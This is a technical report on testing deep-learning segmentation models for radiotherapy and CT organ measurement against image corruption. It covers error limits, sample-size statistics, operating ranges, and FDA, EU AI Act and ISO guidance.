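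Dice is a poor guide to how much work an outline takes to correct. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, reviewers judged some bladder and oesophagus outlines successful despite poor scores, and rejected a lung outline with good ones. Repairing a ragged boundary takes longer than adding a few missing slices at the end of an organ. *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (2025) therefore also measures added path length, the length of outline that someone has to redraw. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) supports such measures as estimates of editing work, but notes that hospitals still have to measure the time saved in practice.

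If saving time were the only criterion, a very lax limit would be justified. Suppose drawing an outline takes 45 minutes, checking an automatic one takes 3, and a share q of the automatic outlines must be redrawn from scratch. The average time per patient is then 3 + 45q minutes, so the model saves time as long as it fails on fewer than about 93 per cent of patients. This calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every failure.

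Acceptance ratings test more directly whether a mask is fit for use. In *The illusory correlation between geometrical similarity and physician satisfaction in heart auto‐segmentation* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026), two oncologists and a medical physicist rated heart outlines of 30 breast cancer patients without knowing which model had drawn each one. "Acceptable" meant usable without editing.

| | Commercial model | Model trained at the hospital |
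|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice | 0.948 | 0.954 |
| Mean HD95 | 6.3 mm | 5.1 mm |
| Accepted by first oncologist | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Accepted by second oncologist | 1 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Accepted by physicist | 4 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The abstract gives an acceptance rate of 93.3 per cent for the hospital's model, which matches none of the three raters' figures. Even the lowest of those, 57 per cent, is far above the commercial model's rate. The raters cared most about the top and bottom borders of the heart and a large vein next to it. Part of the difference between the models may reflect local habits, because the hospital's model was trained on data from 50 of its own patients. But the second oncologist, who worked elsewhere, also strongly preferred the hospital's model.

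Acceptance rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep−learning segmentation model* counted a tumour outline as usable if it scored at least 3 out of 5, where 3 meant it needed some modifications. Lee's raters would have rejected such an outline. One of the two doctors in the tumour study was also consistently stricter about lymph nodes, so the share of usable outlines depends partly on who rates them.

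### Borrowed tolerance values

Many papers treat a Dice of 0.80 as an official minimum, usually citing Task Group 132 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). The group's report, *Use of image registration and fusion algorithms and techniques in radiotherapy* (2017), covers quality control for image registration, which aligns two scans of the same patient. Outlines help check the alignment, since a bladder outline carried from one scan to the other should land on the bladder. The report was not a study of how much error in a neural network's mask a patient can tolerate.

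*Performance of a Vendor System for Systematic Offline Adaptive Breast Helical Radiotherapy* uses the values for their original purpose. It cites a Dice above 0.8 and an average distance under 3 mm, and adds its own requirement that at least 90 per cent of treatment sessions meet them. Other studies apply the values more loosely. *Single-Center Preliminary Experience Treating Endometrial Cancer Patients with Fiducial Markers* lowered the minimum Dice to 0.7 because its cone-beam scans were worse than the planning scans. It compared organs on different days, so a fuller bladder would also lower the score. *Simulation-free cone beam CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for metastatic spinal cord compression* grades any Dice from 0.80 to 1.00 as good for a target at the spine, though it also checks the maximum dose to the cord.

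Even for registration, no single tolerance suits every use. Barry, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Australian Society of Medical Imaging and Radiation Therapy Image Registration*, cite Task Group 132 in recommending that the clinical team set tolerances according to how it will use the registration.

### Should a model tolerate whatever people tolerate?

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues propose a limit that doesn't require a fixed score. If m is a model's average performance and t is the largest visual change that leaves human performance intact, then:

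m(images changed by up to t) ≥ m(original images)

To find t, they showed about 2,000 people photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each photograph contained a car. They did this for eight kinds of change, including noise and blur, and took t as the point where people's accuracy fell significantly. None of 13 image classifiers met the requirement with 95 per cent confidence. Some came very close. Under noise, for example, ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 99.5 to 99.1 per cent. The researchers say the requirement also applies to segmentation, with IoU as the measure, but they did not test it on segmentation.

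The idea suits medical images in one respect, because a developer cannot blame a failure on a bad scan if a doctor could still read it. Boone and colleagues' U-Net would clearly fail by this standard, because it missed white-matter lesions that a trained reader could outline.

Other parts of the proposal are poorly suited to medical segmentation. Radiologists need more than a fifth of a second to outline a tumour, so the experiment would need experts working at normal speed, and few hospitals could recruit more than a handful. With so few, only a large fall in accuracy would be statistically significant. The estimate of t would then be too high, and the model would be required to segment scans that are too corrupted for the experts to segment accurately. The requirement also applies to average performance, so small gains in most patients could offset a severe failure in one.

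Human ability can also be too low a standard. Nobody can see the rectal spacer on CT, so the proposal would set no accuracy requirement for a model that outlines it, even though radiotherapy planners need an accurate outline. Human tolerance is therefore better for deciding which scans a model should handle than how accurate its masks must be.

### A floor, a rate or a drop

Once a hospital has chosen an acceptable error, it can turn it into a limit in several ways. It can require every mask to reach a floor, allow a maximum share of masks below the floor, or allow a maximum drop from the clean score. Suppose three models each segment 100 corrupted scans, and the floor is a Dice of 0.75:

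| Model | Clean mean | Scores on corrupted scans | Every mask at least 0.75 | At most 5% below 0.75 | Mean drop at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | All 0.84 | Pass | Pass | Fail (0.11) |
| B | 0.90 | 97 at 0.89, 3 at 0.05 | Fail | Pass | Pass (0.035) |
| C | 0.72 | All 0.70 | Fail | Fail | Pass (0.02) |

The only model whose masks are all acceptable fails the limit on the drop, while the other two pass. A small drop is not a reason to use a model, though a large one is a good reason to investigate it.

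A floor for every case gives patients the clearest protection, but one faulty reference mask can make a good model fail. A test on a limited number of patients also can't prove that every future mask will reach the floor. A maximum rate is more realistic, provided that it includes a separate limit for collapses. For example, a hospital might allow 5 per cent of masks below 0.75 but only 0.5 per cent below 0.10. Model B would fail this test because 3 per cent of its masks have collapsed.

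The hospital also has to decide whether to count sessions or patients. The breast radiotherapy study measured three sessions for each of 30 patients. Its 90 per cent rule allows nine of the 90 sessions to fail, which could be every session for three patients. Counting patients would reveal this.

### Who bears the cost?

Suppose outlining a scan by hand costs C, a failure that nobody notices does harm H, and a share p of masks fail unnoticed. Automatic outlining is worthwhile only if p × H is less than C, so p must be below C/H. If H is 200 times C, the limit is 0.5 per cent. If a reviewer or an automatic check catches most failures, the model can fail more often. The hospital saves C, but the patient suffers most of H, so a hospital that considers only its own budget will set the limit too high.

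A badly set error limit can harm patients whose scans are often poor, such as people who can't hold their breath, very large people and people with metal implants. If the limit is too strict, they may wait longer for a manual outline or need another scan, which in CT means more radiation. Research studies may also exclude them. If the limit is too lax, they receive most of the bad masks. Both an overall failure rate and an average score can hide this uneven distribution of errors.

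Accepting lower accuracy on poor scans would let the model serve patients such as those with implants, but it would also expose them to larger errors than everyone else. It would be fairer to keep the same clinical error limit for all patients and test the model against it separately for each kind of corruption. Where the model can't meet the limit, the hospital needs to reserve staff time for manual outlining so that these patients don't wait longer for treatment.

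## How should a model be tested before deployment, and what do the rules require?

Before a hospital uses a segmentation model on patients, it needs to know the model's operating range, which is the set of image conditions under which the model stays within the error limits. Regulators expect evidence of robustness but largely let manufacturers choose the corruptions, severity levels and error limits. Whoever runs the test should make those choices before seeing any results.

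### A protocol for liver and spleen volumes

Suppose a hospital wants to measure liver and spleen volumes on CT to follow patients with chronic liver disease. With invented numbers, the test could run as follows:

1. State the use. The model will measure both organs in adults on the hospital's three scanners. A radiographer will glance at each mask but not redraw it.
2. List the expected corruptions. Staff grade 500 randomly chosen recent scans for noise, breathing motion and metal, and count how often each occurs.
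3. Fix the severity levels in physical units. For noise, the levels are 15, 30 and 45 HU added to a good scan. The top level goes beyond anything in the 500 scans, because scanners age and protocols change.
4. Fix the limits to suit the clinical use. Here, a volume error above 10 per cent counts as a failure, and so does an empty mask or a crash. For each organ, the hospital must be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 2 per cent.
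5. Collect the test scans. Experts outline both organs on good scans of 300 patients whom the developer did not use.
6. Run the test. The model segments every clean scan and every corrupted copy, and nobody adjusts it after seeing the results.
7. Report the whole distribution. For each organ, corruption type and severity level, the report gives the median error, the mean of the worst 5 per cent, the single worst case, and the numbers of failures and collapses.
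8. Derive the operating range from the failure counts.

Several of these steps match draft guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in January 2025 for devices that use AI. FDA recommends that manufacturers set clinically justified success criteria before testing, keep the test data away from the developers, and not adjust the model in response to the results. The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and FDA gives three geographically diverse US sites as an example of an adequate number.

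The count in step 2 gives only a rough estimate of how common a corruption is. If 10 of the 500 scans contain metal, the share is 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 3.7 per cent. A corruption that appears in none of the 500 could still affect up to 0.6 per cent of scans, or 12 a year at a hospital that takes 2,000 scans annually.

Simulated corruption can also differ from real corruption, so the hospital should check the final range on real scans near its edge. Sixty such scans without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 5 per cent, but a test of that size is enough to reveal a badly wrong simulation.

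### How many patients does the test need?

If a model fails on none of n independent patients, its true failure rate p may still be above zero. The upper 95 per cent limit is the rate at which n successes in a row would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model is tested on 185 patients without a failure, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1.6 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, researchers need about 3,000 patients without a failure. Each failure raises the limit. With 300 patients, it is 1.0 per cent after no failures, 1.6 per cent after one and 2.1 per cent after two.

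Making corrupted copies of a scan does not increase the number of patients tested. Kang and colleagues corrupted 185 scans in 65 ways to make 12,025 images. Using 12,025 in the formula would give a limit of 0.025 per cent, but the test still covers only 185 people. Suppose one patient in 500 has an unusually shaped liver that the model can't segment. There is a 69 per cent chance that none of the 185 has such a liver, in which case corrupting their scans will not reveal the problem.

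The copies do add some information about a failure rate averaged over many settings. If each of n patients has m copies, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two copies of the same scan, the effective number of independent images is roughly:

n_eff = n · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 12,025 images are equivalent to about 364 independent images, and with ρ = 1, they are equivalent to 185. FDA warns that ignoring repeated measurements can make confidence intervals too narrow, and suggests bootstrap resampling as one remedy. For a corruption test, this means randomly drawing patients, with all the copies of their images, instead of single images.

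A test with the minimum number of patients will also reject many good models. With 300 patients and a limit of 2 per cent, a model can fail on at most one patient and still pass. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, a quarter of the limit, has only a 56 per cent chance of passing. With 600 patients, the test allows six failures, and the same model has a 97 per cent chance of passing. A manufacturer with a good model therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test.

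### From failure counts to an operating range

Suppose the noise test on 300 patients gives these results:

| Added noise | Liver failures | Upper limit | Spleen failures | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 15 HU | 0 | 1.0% | 1 | 1.6% |
| 30 HU | 1 | 1.6% | 6 | 3.9% |
| 45 HU | 7 | 4.3% | 28 | 13% |

The operating range ends at the last level before the upper limit on the failure rate first exceeds 2 per cent, which is 30 HU for the liver and 15 HU for the spleen. At 30 HU, the spleen's observed failure rate is exactly 2 per cent, but the true rate could be almost twice as high, so that level is outside the range.

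The hospital should express the range in total noise, because a program can measure that in a new patient's scan. The squares of independent noise levels add, so if the good scans already contain 12 HU of noise, adding 15 HU gives √(12² + 15²), or about 19 HU, and adding 30 HU gives about 32 HU.

When researchers test many severity levels, one that is too severe may pass by chance. For a single organ and corruption type, they can control this risk by testing upward from the mildest level and stopping at the first one that misses the limit. They can then approve a level that is too severe only if they wrongly approve the mildest such level, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent.

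With two organs and five corruption types, there are ten sequences and ten chances of a mistake. Researchers can compensate by allowing each sequence a 0.5 per cent chance of error instead of 5 per cent. The upper limit after no failures in 300 patients then rises from 1.0 to about 1.75 per cent, and a single failure pushes it above 2 per cent. By this stricter standard, the liver's range would end at 15 HU and the spleen's would include no added noise. The hospital has to choose between the two standards before the test, or it will be tempted to pick the one its model passes.

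A range for noise alone also doesn't cover a noisy scan with a metal implant. Testing every combination is impractical, but the sample of recent scans shows which corruptions occur together, and the hospital can test those pairs.

### Failure under corruption and failure in practice

A corruption test measures how often the model fails when a particular corruption is present. The failure rate in practice also depends on how common each corruption is:

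P(failure) = Σ_c P(c) · P(failure | c)

Here c runs over the image conditions, including good scans, with each scan in exactly one group. In another invented example:

| Condition | Share of scans | Failure rate in that group | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good scan | 93% | 0.2% | 0.19% |
| High noise | 4% | 5% | 0.20% |
| Metal | 2% | 30% | 0.60% |
| Motion | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |

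The total is 1.2 per cent, so the model would meet an overall limit of 2 per cent, even though it fails for nearly a third of the patients with metal, who account for half of all failures. At a hospital with three times as many of these patients and correspondingly fewer good scans, the same model would fail on 2.4 per cent of scans. A manufacturer can report the failure rate for each corruption, but each hospital therefore has to work out its own total.

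In *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation*, Highton, Chong and colleagues (2024) measured how common different noise levels are in a public set of lung CT scans. The most common level was 4 HU. Noise of 10 HU was 0.221 times as common as that, 20 HU was 0.044 times as common, and 50 HU was 0.006 times as common. They weighted a model's average loss of Dice by these relative frequencies, instead of using the fixed weights that Boone and colleagues had chosen by convention.

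Like the fixed weights, these weights are better for estimating typical performance than for testing safety. The mildest level gets 82 per cent of the weight and noise of 100 HU or more gets none, so a model could fail completely at 100 HU without affecting the score. Highton and colleagues measured frequencies only for noise, because metal streaks vary so much in shape that they are hard to quantify in an existing image.

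### Release, reject or refuse

The results can lead to three decisions, and the decision may differ between organs. The hospital can release the model without image restrictions if the model meets the limits under every condition the hospital expects. For the liver, this would require that no scan exceed 32 HU of noise and that the model also meet the limits in the metal and motion tests.

If some expected scans fall outside the range, the hospital can release the model with a filter that rejects them. This works only if the filter can recognise such scans. Noise and metal are fairly easy to measure in a CT image, but breathing motion is harder. If the range ends at 19 HU and the filter's noise estimates can be off by up to 3 HU, the filter should reject any scan with an estimate above 16 HU.

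Manufacturers can also use a filter that discards low-quality images to make a model look more accurate. FDA describes two hypothetical devices that detect skin disease with the same diagnostic model. Device A discards more images as "low quality" than device B and so appears more accurate, but many of the images it discards may be good pictures of difficult cases. FDA recommends reporting the share of discarded images and repeating the analysis as if the model had failed on all of them.

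Suppose a filter rejects 24 of 300 scans and the model fails on 3 of the remaining 276. The failure rate is 1.1 per cent among accepted scans and 9 per cent if all rejected scans count as failures. The second figure overstates the harm, but a buyer can see from the large difference that the low failure rate depends heavily on the filter.

The hospital should refuse the model if it misses the limits on ordinary scans, or if it fails under a common corruption that no filter can recognise reliably. It should also refuse the model if the filter would reject so many scans that little benefit remains. In the noise example, a hospital whose scans often have 25 HU of noise might release the model for the liver but not for the spleen.

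### Testing a purchased model from the outside

A hospital that buys a model usually can't inspect its training data, its weights or the steps that prepare the image, but it can submit scans and compare the model's masks with its own experts' outlines. Highton and colleagues designed a test for this situation that uses a small set of local scans and needs no information about the scanner. Five of the six researchers were affiliated with Aival, a London company.

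Their program converts the CT values back into X-ray absorption, removes the existing noise and simulates the projections. The expected number of photons N that reach a detector is:

N = Q₀ · e^(−S)

Q₀ is the number of photons that would reach the detector with nothing in the beam's path, and S is the total absorption along the beam. The program tunes Q₀ and two other settings until the simulated noise matches the texture of the noise in the hospital's scan. It then lowers Q₀ and reconstructs a noisier image. A count of N photons varies by about √N, so the relative noise doubles when the number of photons falls to a quarter.

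To simulate metal, the program places a steel cylinder in the spine before it computes the projections. This makes the streaks depend on the patient's anatomy, which is an advantage over pasting an artefact onto a finished image.

The researchers tried the method on 30 liver scans with four networks that they had trained themselves. The table gives the clean Dice score and the weighted average loss from noise and metal:

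| Network | Clean Dice | Loss from noise | Loss from metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D U-Net | 0.808 | 0.123 | 0.111 |
| 3D U-Net with nnU-Net's augmentation | 0.862 | 0.128 | 0.106 |
| 3D U-Net with a narrow intensity window | 0.908 | 0.217 | 0.155 |
| nnU-Net | 0.962 | 0.061 | 0.070 |

The narrow window cuts off all values outside −60 to 160 HU, the range around the liver. It raised the score on clean images by 0.100 but made the drop in score caused by noise three-quarters larger. A buyer can't see this preparation step in a commercial product, but can detect its effect by testing the product on clean and noisy images.

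Highton and colleagues' averages don't support their conclusion that the window makes results on degraded scans worse. Subtracting the loss from the clean score gives 0.691 under noise with the window and 0.685 without it, and 0.753 and 0.697 for metal. The window makes the network less stable but not less accurate on average, although the network may still do worse with it at the highest severity levels. The 3D U-Net's loss under noise on liver scans was also slightly larger with nnU-Net's augmentation than without it, although Highton and colleagues write that the augmentation made the network more robust.

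The motion test barely reduced performance on liver scans, but this is weak evidence of robustness. The simulation rotates all slices above or below a certain point, as if the patient had moved once between slices. When the researchers varied the angle, they kept this break 10 mm below the organ, so it never cut through the liver. On lung scans, a break beside a nodule sometimes improved the mask because it coincided with the nodule's edge. The researchers therefore recommend choosing the position of simulated motion and implants at random. Their simulation also omits breathing and heartbeat during a slice. They cite a study in which radiologists found motion artefacts bad enough to affect interpretation in 30 per cent of outpatients' CT scans.

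Thirty patients are enough to compare products that differ as much as nnU-Net and the plain U-Net do here, but far too few to show that failures are rare. Even with no failures among them, the upper limit on the failure rate would be almost 10 per cent.

Hospitals could test a model on more patients by working together. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform that sends models to hospitals and collects only the scores, so patients' scans stay where they are. The FeTS challenge used MedPerf to run its 41 brain tumour models. MedPerf can also include commercial models available only through an online interface, but hospitals then have to send the scans to the company's service.

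Twenty hospitals with 150 patients each would together have the 3,000 needed for a limit of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. That limit would apply to the whole group, so one hospital could still have a much higher rate. If each hospital ran the same corruption program on its own scans, the group could also compare failure rates for each corruption type.

A purchase contract should allow the hospital to test the model on altered scans and publish the results. It should also require the supplier to announce every update, because a test applies only to the version tested. In the United States, manufacturers can get approval for planned changes in advance under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). They can then make those changes without a new application for each one, so a model may change several times after a hospital has tested it.

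### What the rules and guidelines ask for

None of the main rules and guidelines prescribes a list of corruptions with severity levels, or a minimum score for segmentation. FDA's 2025 draft comes closest to recommending a corruption test. It advises manufacturers to assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data" where the risk justifies it. Extra noise after a dose reduction would clearly qualify. The draft mentions that rotation, changes in light and random noise can disturb image classifiers, but it does not specify how strong these should be in a test.

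FDA also recommends reporting results separately for each type of imaging equipment, and labels that list compatible devices, acquisition protocols and known limitations. A manufacturer could publish an operating range on the label. But FDA cautions that telling users about a significant risk may not be enough to control it. A warning in the manual against using noisy scans would therefore be weaker protection than a filter that rejects them.

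These recommendations are not binding and were still in draft in autumn 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that FDA has made the final version one of its top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The manufacturer must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use. The article does not define "appropriate" or name any image corruptions. The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually include corruption tests.

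The dates changed in June 2026, when EU governments gave final approval to amendments, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The high-risk rules now start in two stages, in December 2027 and August 2028, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The earlier date is for uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Medical software normally counts as high-risk because of medical-device law instead, so the August 2028 date probably applies to it.

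According to *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (Wery, 2026), the amendments also aim to remove double regulation, so it is less certain how the requirements will apply to medical devices. The EU's medical-device regulation already requires software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended use, but it likewise sets no required score for segmentation.

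Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, manufacturers identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, reduce unacceptable risks and keep monitoring the device after release. They set the acceptable level of risk themselves. One common method estimates the probability of harm by multiplying the probability of a hazardous situation by the probability that it leads to harm. If 1.2 per cent of masks fail, and one failure in ten goes unnoticed and changes a patient's treatment, the probability of harm is 0.12 per cent, or about 2.4 patients a year at a hospital with 2,000 annual scans. A corruption test can estimate the first probability, but estimating the second requires a study of how staff use the masks. The FDA refers manufacturers to this standard and to AAMI CR34971, a companion guide for machine learning.

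Two voluntary guidelines address robustness more directly. One is FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline for AI in healthcare. It recommends listing early on the variations that a model may meet in practice and testing the model against them, but leaves the choice of tests and limits to each project.

Maleki, Moy and colleagues (2024) provide a checklist, *RIDGE*, for research papers on medical segmentation. They ask researchers to measure how Dice and IoU change as images vary, to report unsuccessful results as well as successful ones, and to show the worst cases. They also ask for confidence intervals and for sample sizes in patients. They mention noise and artefacts, but define robustness as consistent performance under "minor perturbations", so a paper could satisfy the robustness item without testing severe corruption. Because RIDGE concerns reporting, a paper can meet every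 item even if its model fails badly.

Regulators could require a common format for results without setting a limit on failures. If every manufacturer had to report failures by structure, corruption type and severity level, along with the number of patients, hospitals could compare products and apply their own limits.

### Watching the model after release

Scans can change after a model enters use, for example when a hospital lowers its CT dose, replaces a scanner or starts treating more patients with implants. The FDA recommends monitoring for such changes, but it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, where a manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA also notes that users are less likely to notice a decline in performance when the process is highly automated.

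US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but many bad masks will probably never be reported. A doctor who sees an empty spleen mask will probably redraw it without telling the manufacturer, and nobody can report a failure they didn't notice. The number of reports therefore can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

A hospital can collect better data itself by recording every rejected scan, empty mask and redrawn outline. Suppose it processes 167 scans a month and the filter normally rejects 5 per cent of them, or about eight. Seventeen or more rejections in a month would rarely happen by chance, so they would be a good reason to check the scanner and rerun the corruption test.

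To find silent failures, an expert also needs to review a random sample of accepted masks. Checking 20 a month gives 240 a year, and if all of them are good, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.2 per cent. The reviewer could also check extra scans near the edge of the operating range, where failures are more likely, but should count them separately so that they don't distort the overall estimate.
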